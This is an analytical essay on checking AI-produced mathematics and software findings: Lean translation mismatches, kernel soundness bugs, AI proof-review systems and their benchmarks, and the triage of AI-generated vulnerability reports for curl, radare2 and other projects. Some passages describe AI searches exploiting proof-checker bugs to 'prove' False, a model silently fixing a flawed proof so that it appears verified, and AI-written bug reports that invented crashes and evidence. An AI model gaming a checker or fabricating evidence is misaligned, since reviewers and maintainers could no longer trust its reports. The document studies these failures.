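*Learning to Disprove* originally contained such an error. In one of its examples, a model has to find a counterexample to a theorem which concludes that the 14th term of a sequence of whole numbers is not 523. The 14th term of a counterexample must therefore be 523, but in an earlier draft the model had to find a sequence where that term was not 523. It gave one whose 14th term was 0, and the draft labelled the answer correct. Li and colleagues have since corrected the example, but they do not say whether the problems used for training had the same error.

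*PaperFormalizer* makes this kind of error easier to catch. It lists each assumption of the Lean theorem next to the matching phrase in the paper and marks any assumptions the paper leaves implicit. The author can then check the statement without reading the Lean proof.

### Proofs that take another route

A proof can be mistranslated even when its theorem is translated correctly. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a flawed proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only Lean's acceptance might conclude that the original proof was sound.

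The researchers found similar mismatches in a much longer proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, both as a paper and in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of one function, up to order m, using those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker.

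The difference comes from how fast the terms shrink in each argument's infinite sum, which has one term for each frequency k. The terms shrink roughly like 1/|k|³ in the paper's argument and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean argument, and the faster decay requires one more derivative. A later bound involving the fluid's pressure also differs, as does the method of proving it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reviewer cannot use the Lean proof to check whether Lemma 8.6 is true as printed.

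Such mismatches are likely whenever an AI may keep revising until Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, because repairing a flawed step then counts as success. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, recommends giving each definition and lemma in the text its own counterpart in the formal proof. This makes the text and the formal proof easier to compare, but someone still has to compare them.

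### Faults in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file on July 28 to a short proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

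The bug concerned nested inductive types, a way of defining new kinds of object, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. For some of these definitions, the kernel skipped part of its checking, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A proof exploiting the bug could also pass comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

Nanoda, an independent program that checks Lean proofs, also accepted Kumar's proof. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the proof exploited a different one in it. A later kernel bug let through a false proof, and Lean's developers found that nanoda accepted that one too. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a file designed to fool all of them.

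Faults outside the kernel can have the same effect. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code disagreed about whether a piece of text was empty, a contradiction that was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof that relies on compiled code needs an extra axiom, so a system that allows only Lean's standard axioms would have rejected this one.

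A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a bug in the proof assistant's kernel by chance. The risk is greater when a system searches for anything the kernel will accept, because a bug may be easier to find than a valid proof.

Confidence in a concrete counterexample depends less on any one checker. Ramos and colleagues verified Alpöge's map with Isabelle's kernel, which is separate from Lean's, and anyone can calculate by hand that the map sends two different points to the same point. Arithmetic alone would also confirm a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture if someone found a starting number whose sequence returned to that number without ever reaching 1.

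## Reviewing proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

Most proofs are never checked with a proof assistant, because translating current research into a language like Lean can take experts months or years. A model can still read an ordinary proof and list the steps that look wrong. Some of these suspicions are easy to settle by giving a counterexample or redoing a calculation. Many others are claims that a step does not follow from the ones before it. A person or another model can check these only by reading the step and judging it, and may make the same mistake as the author.

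### Cutting a proof into blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of a formal proof but keep the ordinary language. They divide a proof into blocks, each of which has three parts:

(P, c, π)

P is the list of assumptions, c is the conclusion, and π is the argument from P to c. Two further records connect the blocks. The first lists the other blocks whose conclusions each block uses. These links must not form a loop, since that would be circular reasoning. The second lists the assumptions each block inherits, so that "let S be a vector space" at the start of a chapter applies to every lemma in it.

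The review has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as blocks. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. A separate model call examines each block. It takes the blocks that this one relies on as correct, and judges whether the argument establishes the conclusion. It also judges whether the argument meets the assumptions of every block it uses.
3. Another call, the calibrator, reads all the objections and discards those that are too minor for the chosen standard.
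4. The system repeats the procedure several times and keeps every error that any run reported.

One of the researchers' examples is a faulty solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem. Early on, it proves that a set S never contains both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, so the step is invalid. The two statements are far apart in the original solution, but the model that examined the lemma's block received both together and caught the error.

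A model that rewrites a proof can repair it by accident, as GPT-6 Astra did when it translated a flawed factorization into Lean. The comparison in step 1 reduces this risk, but it also relies on a model's judgement.

### Errors that referees marked

Barkallah and colleagues took their hardest test from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and referee the proofs that AI systems submit. The researchers began with 39 submissions, dropped one system whose proofs had a great many errors, and kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed. This left 13 proofs that needed major revision and 3 that were essentially flawless. The referees had marked and explained 24 distinct errors in these 16 proofs.

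GPT-5.5 reviewed every proof both in blocks and as a whole. In both cases, it was prompted to check definitions and cited results and to look for counterexamples. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while the whole-proof review found 54% with 76% precision. Further runs raised the block method's recall to 71% but hardly changed that of the whole-proof review.

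There were only 24 errors, so the gap between 54% and 66% is about three errors. Keeping only the proofs on which referees agreed may also have favoured errors that are easy to recognise.

### Errors that authors corrected

A second test used 100 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv. Each paper's authors had later posted a new version with a note saying they had corrected a particular lemma or theorem, and these notes identify 109 errors. The reviewing model, GPT-5.4 mini, received each paper in full. Even when the researchers combined eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the listed errors, although the block method found more and raised fewer objections that matched no listed error.

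Precision on this test was low for both methods, partly because the reference set is incomplete, as it was in PROBE's test of bug reports. An author's note covers only the errors that the author noticed and chose to mention. If a reviewer reports one error that is in the note, one real error that is not, and one false error, its true precision is 2/3, but the test would score it as 1/3.

Barkallah and colleagues therefore call their precision figures lower bounds. This is not quite right, because the notes often give only the location of an error, so a report that names the right lemma for the wrong reason counts as correct and raises the measured precision. The First Proof test avoids both problems, since a report has to give the right reason and several referees looked for errors throughout each proof.

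### A proposer and a validator

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe OSVerify, which separates listing from checking as the code-review systems do. The *proposer* examines the whole proof, then splits it in two, and splits each part again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces. It lists possible errors in each piece, always with the full proof available. The *validator* takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error, and the proof's score is

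the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one suspected error receives.

If the score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

The system is meant for researchers who have far more AI-written proofs than experts can read. They want to discard as many wrong proofs as possible but must not lose the rare correct one. Nie and colleagues limited the share of correct proofs that a method could reject, and measured how many wrong proofs it rejected within that limit. The table gives the results for a limit of 5%. Nie and colleagues used an older, weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate the situation in which problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve.

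| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

(A score of 0% means that the method rejected too many correct proofs, so it could stay within the limit only by accepting everything.)

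Adding more votes on the whole proof, up to 64, brought little further improvement. Asking about one specific error helped much more. On the First Proof problems, the same model scored 0.68 at separating right from wrong when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The developers ran this evaluation themselves and picked each threshold using the same proofs they report results on. This inflates the results of every method with a threshold, including voting. The sets are also small. The First Proof set has 35 correct proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* by Liu (2026), one of the developers. A 5% limit on wrong rejections therefore allows only one, and the result can depend heavily on how a method scores one or two proofs.

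OSVerify's validator can also check errors that another system proposes. When it checked the errors that pseudo-formalization proposed on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong proofs rejected within the 5% limit rose from 89.6% to 94.4%.

### An error that twelve AI reviews missed

The developers also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 preprints in which OpenAI announced AI-written solutions to major problems. Experts confirmed that it found a mistake in each, though the main conclusions still held after the corrections. Its precision on these preprints is unknown because there is no count of its false objections.

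The Manin constant conjecture, that a certain whole number attached to an elliptic curve is always 1, had been open for more than 50 years. *On The Manin Constant* (2026), by Chi, Liu and Nie, gives a proof and describes how the researchers used AI to find it. Early on, AI agents claimed to have proved the conjecture, but the researchers noticed that the argument showed only that the number divides another known quantity, which is a weaker result. After further prompting, ChatGPT-6 Pro produced a proof that the number is 1.

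Twelve rounds of AI review, which Liu says used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. People who had read the draft hadn't noticed anything wrong either. OSVerify found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix it. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so a stronger model probably doesn't explain the difference.

Liu also describes an AI-assisted proof by Tang of another conjecture. OSVerify found a serious error in the proof that a review by OpenAI's coding agent Codex had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof again.

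These cases are good reasons not to rely on a series of reviews that found no errors, but they are weak evidence of how much better OSVerify is than ordinary review. Liu co-wrote both OSVerify and the Manin paper, and developers are more likely to write about their tool's successes than about errors it missed. The cases also don't show whether an ordinary review with the same total computation would have found the errors.

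### 717 issues in 200 preprints

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built a larger test, MathErrataBench, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The test contains 200 arXiv preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and 717 issues, most of which come from corrections in later versions of the same papers. Eleven models reviewed each preprint once, without a scaffold.

GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%. GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue in only 92 of the 200 papers, and in 24 of those it also correctly described every issue and its severity.

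The average model found 53% of broken proof steps but only 35% of the places where the text claims more than the mathematics supports. A typical broken claim among the theorems is that an error shrinks like h⁴, when expanding the formula gives h³, which a reader can check by calculation. In one overclaim, a paper's text says the method converges faster than linearly, but its analysis proves only a linear rate. To notice this, a model has to compare the sentence with a proof elsewhere in the paper.

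These scores measure recall only. The list of issues is incomplete, so the K2 Team did not penalise extra reports. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 reports per paper, or 3,000 in total, and found 555 listed issues. The other models made two to seven reports per paper. Many of GPT-6 Astra's extra reports may be correct, but an author would have to read them all to find out. The K2 Team ran the evaluation and included its own model, which came eighth. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to match reports to listed issues, and has not measured whether Luna favours OpenAI's two entries.

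### Grading the same proof sixteen times

A reviewing model may give a different verdict each time it reads the same proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much repeated grading helps. They planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions worth between 0 and 7 points. Two experts graded each solution. They gave the same grade 58% of the time, and their agreement score was 0.76 out of 1.

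With ordinary grading, no model reached an agreement score of 0.70 with the experts, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best score was 0.53. Taking the most common grade from 16 runs made the grades more stable and raised the average agreement score by about 5%.

Voting did little to correct a model's tendency to mark too generously or too harshly. The table shows the average difference between four models' grades and the experts' when the models had the correct solution and the marking scheme. Positive numbers mean the model was too generous.

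| Model | One run | Most common grade of 16 | Arguing for each grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

If a model usually overlooks a certain gap, it will overlook it in most of its 16 runs, and the vote will repeat the mistake. The last column shows the researchers' own method, in which the model writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair these justifications are. For three of the four models, this reduced the bias far more than voting did. However, the researchers set the models' randomness very low, so voting had little variation to average out. It might help more at an ordinary setting.

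### Google's reviews for authors

Google has offered thousands of researchers AI reviews from the tool described in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). One agent divides a paper into segments and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Other agents review the segments with access to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check whether cited papers and theorems exist.

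The researchers explain why they don't simply repeat a review many times. If each pass lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, a reader would have to check about 100 issues from ten passes to find one.

The tool found 26 of 29 known errors (89.7%) in the equations or proofs of 26 published papers, while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about certain maps between spaces when given the single request. The tool constructed a counterexample, which also showed that the paper's proof of its main theorem fails. The study gives no count of false alarms on these papers. Gemini's training data may also have included some of the published corrections, which would inflate both scores.

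In late 2025 and early 2026, authors could have the tool review their papers before submitting them to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, or ICML, a machine learning conference. The STOC version dealt only with mathematics. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and together reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Google then surveyed the authors.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
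|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the review very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found it mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Other published figures differ. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports 869 responses from ICML authors, 73.3% of whom found the review very or mostly helpful. It gives the 35.4% who learned of a gap as a share of authors whose papers contain theory. For STOC, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that the review was helpful to 97% of the authors who agreed to let Google publish their answers.

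Authors' satisfaction with a review is a poor guide to its precision. More than 90% of the authors in the table found the review helpful, but more than a third did not consider it even mostly factual. Authors know their own papers well enough to discard false objections quickly, and finding one real error may be worth reading ten false objections. A conference referee who knows the paper less well would find the same review harder to use.

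Such a survey also can't measure recall, because an author doesn't know which errors the tool missed. An author may be happy with a review that corrected the notation even if the proof is still wrong. People with the strongest opinions may also be more likely to respond. ICML authors had about 4,500 papers reviewed, so the 869 responses cover at most a fifth of them. The last row of the table is more informative than the others because it covers work that authors did, but it relies on their memory, and nobody confirmed that the gaps were real.

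### A gap in a cryptography paper

One error that Gemini found is documented from start to finish. It was in *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, a preprint by Guan and Yogev. A SNARG is a short certificate that a computation was done correctly, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. Guan and Yogev claimed to build SNARGs for NP, a very broad class of problems, using only the "learning with errors" (LWE) assumption. Cryptographers had long wanted such a result. They trust this assumption and believe it would hold even against quantum computers.

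The paper's construction uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest called a shadow. When two different proofs look the same in the part under examination, the paper's definition requires their shadows to be identical for every choice of the random numbers. The construction makes them identical only with high probability, so a few choices may give different shadows.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal Google model reviewed the preprint. The prompt told the model to write a review, criticise and revise its findings, and then repeat the process. The final review objected that the security argument depends on the stricter requirement. That argument assumes that only one shadow is possible once someone has committed to a proof. An attacker who found the rare random numbers for which the shadows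 differ might be able to produce a valid certificate for a false claim.

Woodruff and colleagues sent the critique to the cryptographers Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who independently reviewed the paper and the model's output. They confirmed that the gap was fatal to the proof and noted that the model had also raised some less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev agreed. Mohnblatt (2026), a cryptographer who had no part in the review, reports in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* that Guan and Yogev announced they did not know how to fix the problem, and later withdrew the main claim but kept some of their other results.

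Nobody forged a certificate, so there is no concrete demonstration of the error like the one a failing test gives for a bug in code. The flaw is a missing justification, so the theorem may still be true. But the objection was specific enough for Jain and Jin to check by comparing the definition with the construction and looking for places where the security argument relies on the difference. Mohnblatt points out that one success does not show how often the technique works or how many false objections it produces.

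### What agreement is worth

Imagine that a draft has a 50% chance of containing an error, that a reviewer notices half of all errors, and that no reviewer ever objects to a sound proof. If one reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the draft contains an error falls from 1/2 to 1/3. What eleven more clean reviews add depends on how similar the reviewers are:

- If each reviewer has a separate 50% chance of noticing the error, all twelve will miss it only once in 4,096 times. The chance that the draft contains an error falls to 1 in 4,097.
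- If all the reviewers notice the same half of errors and overlook the other half, the last eleven reviews add nothing, and the chance stays at 1/3.

Real reviewers are somewhere between these extremes, and MathErrataBench suggests that even different models are far from independent. Given the 11 models' individual scores, fewer than one of the 717 issues would be expected to be missed by all of them if they missed issues independently. In fact, all 11 missed the same 72 issues, so the models probably share blind spots, as models seemed to in PROBE.

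A review adds more if it differs from the earlier ones. Mohnblatt reports that the security company ZK Security gets better results when a different model checks the first model's findings, though he cautions that the effect may not be real. Asking the same model a different question can also help. OSVerify's validator and the method that argues for each grade both did better than voting this way.

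One clear counterexample outweighs any number of reviews that found no error, because anyone can check it without relying on the reviewers. For example, a reader can confirm that {1, −2} contains a positive and a negative number but not the negative of either, even if twelve reviewers have approved the step that this set refutes.

*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) follows this rule. Its author developed a long proof with GPT-5.6 Sol over about four days and had the AI search for counterexamples to proposed intermediate lemmas. When it found one, the author removed the claim. When AI reviewers agreed that the argument was sound, the author took this as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself". The author describes the proof as preliminary and invites readers to report errors.

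## The difference between a reproduced bug and one worth fixing

A crashing input or a failing test shows how a program behaves. A person still has to decide whether that behaviour is wrong, whether it is dangerous and whether fixing it is worth the time. AI systems now produce such inputs and tests quickly and cheaply, so these decisions take up more of the time of a software project's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

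### Four standards

A bug report can meet any of these standards:

- *Reproduced*: running the witness produces the reported behaviour.
- *Real defect*: the behaviour is wrong, given what the program is supposed to do.
- *Security problem*: an attacker could realistically use the defect to cause harm.
- *Worth fixing*: someone should spend time on it, given what else they could be doing.

Reproducible behaviour may not be a defect. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for security flaws. The reports came with scripts or inputs that reproduce the behaviour. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that three of the 45 were not bugs and one was completely wrong. Following the advice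 in the wrong one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. In Granberry and colleagues' blind review, about 30% of the reproduced bugs were also not real.

A real defect may not be a security problem. curl, which checks that a secure website's certificate covers its address, wrongly accepted a certificate for `*.example.com` when the address was `.example.com`. The maintainers fixed this in December 2025 and added tests. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow an address that starts with a dot, so an attack would generally need someone with privileges on the victim's own machine. The person who reported the bug wanted it to have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and ruled in June 2026 that the bug was not a vulnerability.

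That bug was still worth a small repair, so a bug can be worth fixing without being a security problem. Conversely, a maintainer may decline to fix a real vulnerability because attackers can rarely reach the affected code. If two people report the same vulnerability, the second report can be fully correct but require no further repair.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its project to find vulnerabilities in open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By November 2, 2026, the totals covered about a year of findings, and the company had reported bugs to 680 projects.

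| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported to maintainers without this review | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
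| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the candidates include every distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produced. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, decide whether each is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report. Anthropic reported 63% of the disclosed findings without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked findings may include false positives.

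Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% gives a reasonable estimate of the real vulnerabilities Claude has found, nearly 36,000, only if the reviewed candidates were a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings when it reports reviewed bugs, and it doesn't explain in detail how it chooses which candidates to send to the firms. If it sends those with the clearest evidence, a larger share of the rest will be false. Selecting by severity could bias the rate in either direction, since the most alarming claims might be the best supported or the most exaggerated.

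Let q be the share of valid findings among the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. The share of all candidates that are valid is then

(6,009 + 31,590q) / 37,966.

If q is 94%, the overall share is also 94%. If q is 50%, the overall share is 57%, and if q is 20%, it is 32%. The published totals alone allow any overall share from 16% to 99%. Reviewing a random sample of 400 of the remaining candidates would narrow this range by estimating q to within about five percentage points.

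The firms' count of "valid" bugs also includes ones that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the kinds of attack the project tries to resist. Anthropic counts them because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. The 94.2% is therefore a poor measure of how many findings are worth fixing.

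Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, although patches lag behind reports. It is better to read the 12.4% as a minimum for the share worth fixing. It will rise, because some reports were only days old and overloaded maintainers may not have reached others.

### How curl's reports changed

In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg showed an example of the AI-written reports that curl used to receive. The AI had made up the supposedly faulty function, the crash, and the debugging session presented as evidence of the crash. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, partly to discourage such submissions. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they have practically disappeared since spring 2026. He mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

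Accurate reports replaced them, in much larger numbers. Curl received one report every 50 hours on average in 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. By April 2026 it was receiving one every 20 hours, and for several days in October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly emails of April 18 and October 24.

Many accurate reports describe bugs that are not vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, the maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities and classed another 30% as ordinary bugs. The share of ordinary bugs averaged about 43% for the year up to November. Of the 45 reports from OSS Scanner, the maintainers judged 5 (11%) to be vulnerabilities and 36 (80%) to be ordinary bugs. That means 91% described a real defect, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms judged valid. So most reports can describe real defects even when few describe security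 problems, at least in a program that experts have searched for decades.

The drop to 11% happened partly because the curl project has been raising the bar for LOW, its lowest severity level. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that AI models find strange combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that hardly anyone would use. Some of these combinations make it misbehave every time, so a developer who tried one would notice at once.

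Even experts find the boundary hard to judge. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a report as a vulnerability, then retracted that and called it just a bug. The classification matters because people have installed curl's library about thirty billion times, and each new CVE prompts security teams around the world to check and update their copies. The curl project can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities, since someone else could issue the CVE on appeal.

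OSS Scanner has also found a serious flaw in curl. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic used it to find a memory error that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Her report included a complete setup for reproducing it. Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

### Hundreds of reports at once, and the same report many times

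Radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, known as pancake, who works on it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes receiving 372 reports from OSS Scanner in a single email. Each included a reproducer and a log of the crash or other evidence. Pancake could test every report and noticed no false positives.

The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours, which was impossible for 372. The maintainer's employer agreed to free up a couple of weeks, and pancake fixed about 200 of the bugs in four days with the help of several AI agents. The agents also searched for similar mistakes elsewhere, and the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program.

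The radare2 and curl accounts measure different things, although radare2's looks more favorable to AI review. Pancake reports that the bugs were real but doesn't say how many were security problems by a standard like curl's. The codebases also differ. Curl has a team of experienced security reviewers and had already fixed hundreds of bugs found by other AI tools, so the easier vulnerabilities were probably gone.

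When many people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He asked people who find a bug with AI to read the documentation and write a patch as well, because someone else has probably found the same bug.

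Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. Maintainers usually keep a vulnerability secret until they have a fix, but Tarreau argues that this is pointless if anyone with a widely available tool could find and publish it the next day. Even one organisation can report the same bug more than once. Anthropic's totals for reports sent and acknowledged were lower in November than in October, mainly because it discovered that many of its findings were duplicates of each other.

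### Reducing thousands of findings to 99

GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot in which they did more of the checking before contacting open-source maintainers. They used MDASH, a Microsoft scaffold with more than 100 specialised agents. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), some agents flag possible vulnerabilities and others argue against them. The system then merges duplicate findings and tries to prove that the remaining ones are real.

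In the pilot, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then verified the findings by hand and worked out how to fix them, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). They spent an average of about two days on each project. Wolf and Cochran write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) that thousands of raw findings became 99 private reports to six projects.

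By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 (56%) and released 14 of those fixes to users. Anthropic describes the 12.4% in its totals as counting released fixes, and by that measure the pilot's rate was 14%. The six projects belonged to a GitHub security funding programme, so their maintainers may have been readier than most to act on reports. The published results don't show how many of the discarded findings were real, so the filtering may have removed some bugs worth fixing along with the duplicates and errors.

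### What it costs to decide

Running an AI scan is now much cheaper than reviewing its results. Stenberg's talk quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. Scanning a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spends 30 minutes on each finding, the review costs $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

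Thirty minutes per report may be too low. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick, which took part in the GitHub pilot, estimates that it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report for curl takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several members of the security team. Accurate reports also take longer to assess than invented ones, which an expert can often dismiss quickly. At half an hour each, Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report bugs.

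The time maintainers spend per useful result depends on whether "useful" means a real defect or a vulnerability. Suppose that curl's maintainers took four hours to assess each of the 45 OSS Scanner reports, or 180 hours in total. That is about 4.4 hours for each real defect, but 36 hours for each vulnerability. A project that wants to remove every bug might consider that time well spent, while one that is short of people and mainly wants to protect its users might not. Stenberg welcomed the reports, but writes that curl may reconsider taking part if future findings are as trivial.

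Maintainers disagree about where the bottleneck is. Stenberg finds that curl's fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the GitHub pilot, considers fixing the hard part. Microsoft had already reviewed Netty's reports manually, which may explain some of the difference.

### Requiring a witness with every report

The best argument for requiring a witness is that someone has to produce one anyway. Developers need it to understand the bug, confirm that their fix works and write a test that catches the bug if it returns. If the reporter doesn't supply it, the work falls to a small team that may be receiving reports from hundreds of people. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the harder parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg observes that it now takes only a prompt or two. The requirement would also have stopped the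 invented report in his talk, because the crash it described could not be reproduced.

GitHub has gone further and now requires reports about its own products to include a working proof of concept that shows how an attacker could use the flaw and what harm would follow.

Such rules will exclude some real bugs, since even ANYPoC could not confirm more than a third of those in its test. A project could reduce this loss by accepting a precise written argument when the reporter explains why a demonstration isn't possible. Projects also have to check the witnesses they receive, since some will be invalid.

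Reproducers can help identify duplicate reports, but only after a bug has been fixed. The maintainer can then run the other reproducers on the repaired program, and those that no longer work probably triggered the same bug. Until then, someone has to compare the reports, and two inputs that trigger the same bug may crash the program in different places.

Severity is harder to determine by running code, because it depends on how people use the software and what an attacker can control. Curl's maintainers agreed with the severity ratings on only 4 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports. They lowered the one MEDIUM rating to LOW and decided that the other 40 findings, all rated LOW, were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that human reporters also misjudge severity, almost always by overstating it.

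Fixes also need human judgement. OSS Scanner proposed patches for many of the curl findings, and a few were almost right, but most took human work. For radare2, pancake found that the proposed patches often fixed a symptom but not its cause, overlooked design decisions or missed similar bugs in nearby code. A patch with any of these faults can still stop the reproducer from working, so the developer has to understand the code before accepting it.

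## Comparison with fuzzing

Fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs, found many crashes long before language models could read code. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016.

### How a fuzzer finds a crash

Most modern fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, which means that they use a record of the code each input executes to decide what to try next. They repeat a short cycle:

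1. A person supplies some starting inputs, called seeds, such as a few small image files for a program that reads images.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits, deleting a piece or splicing in part of another input. This is *mutation*.
3. It runs the program on the result. The compiler has already added small counters to the program, which record the branches that each run takes. This is *instrumentation*.
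4. If the run took a branch that no earlier input had taken, the fuzzer adds the new input to its collection. Otherwise it discards it.
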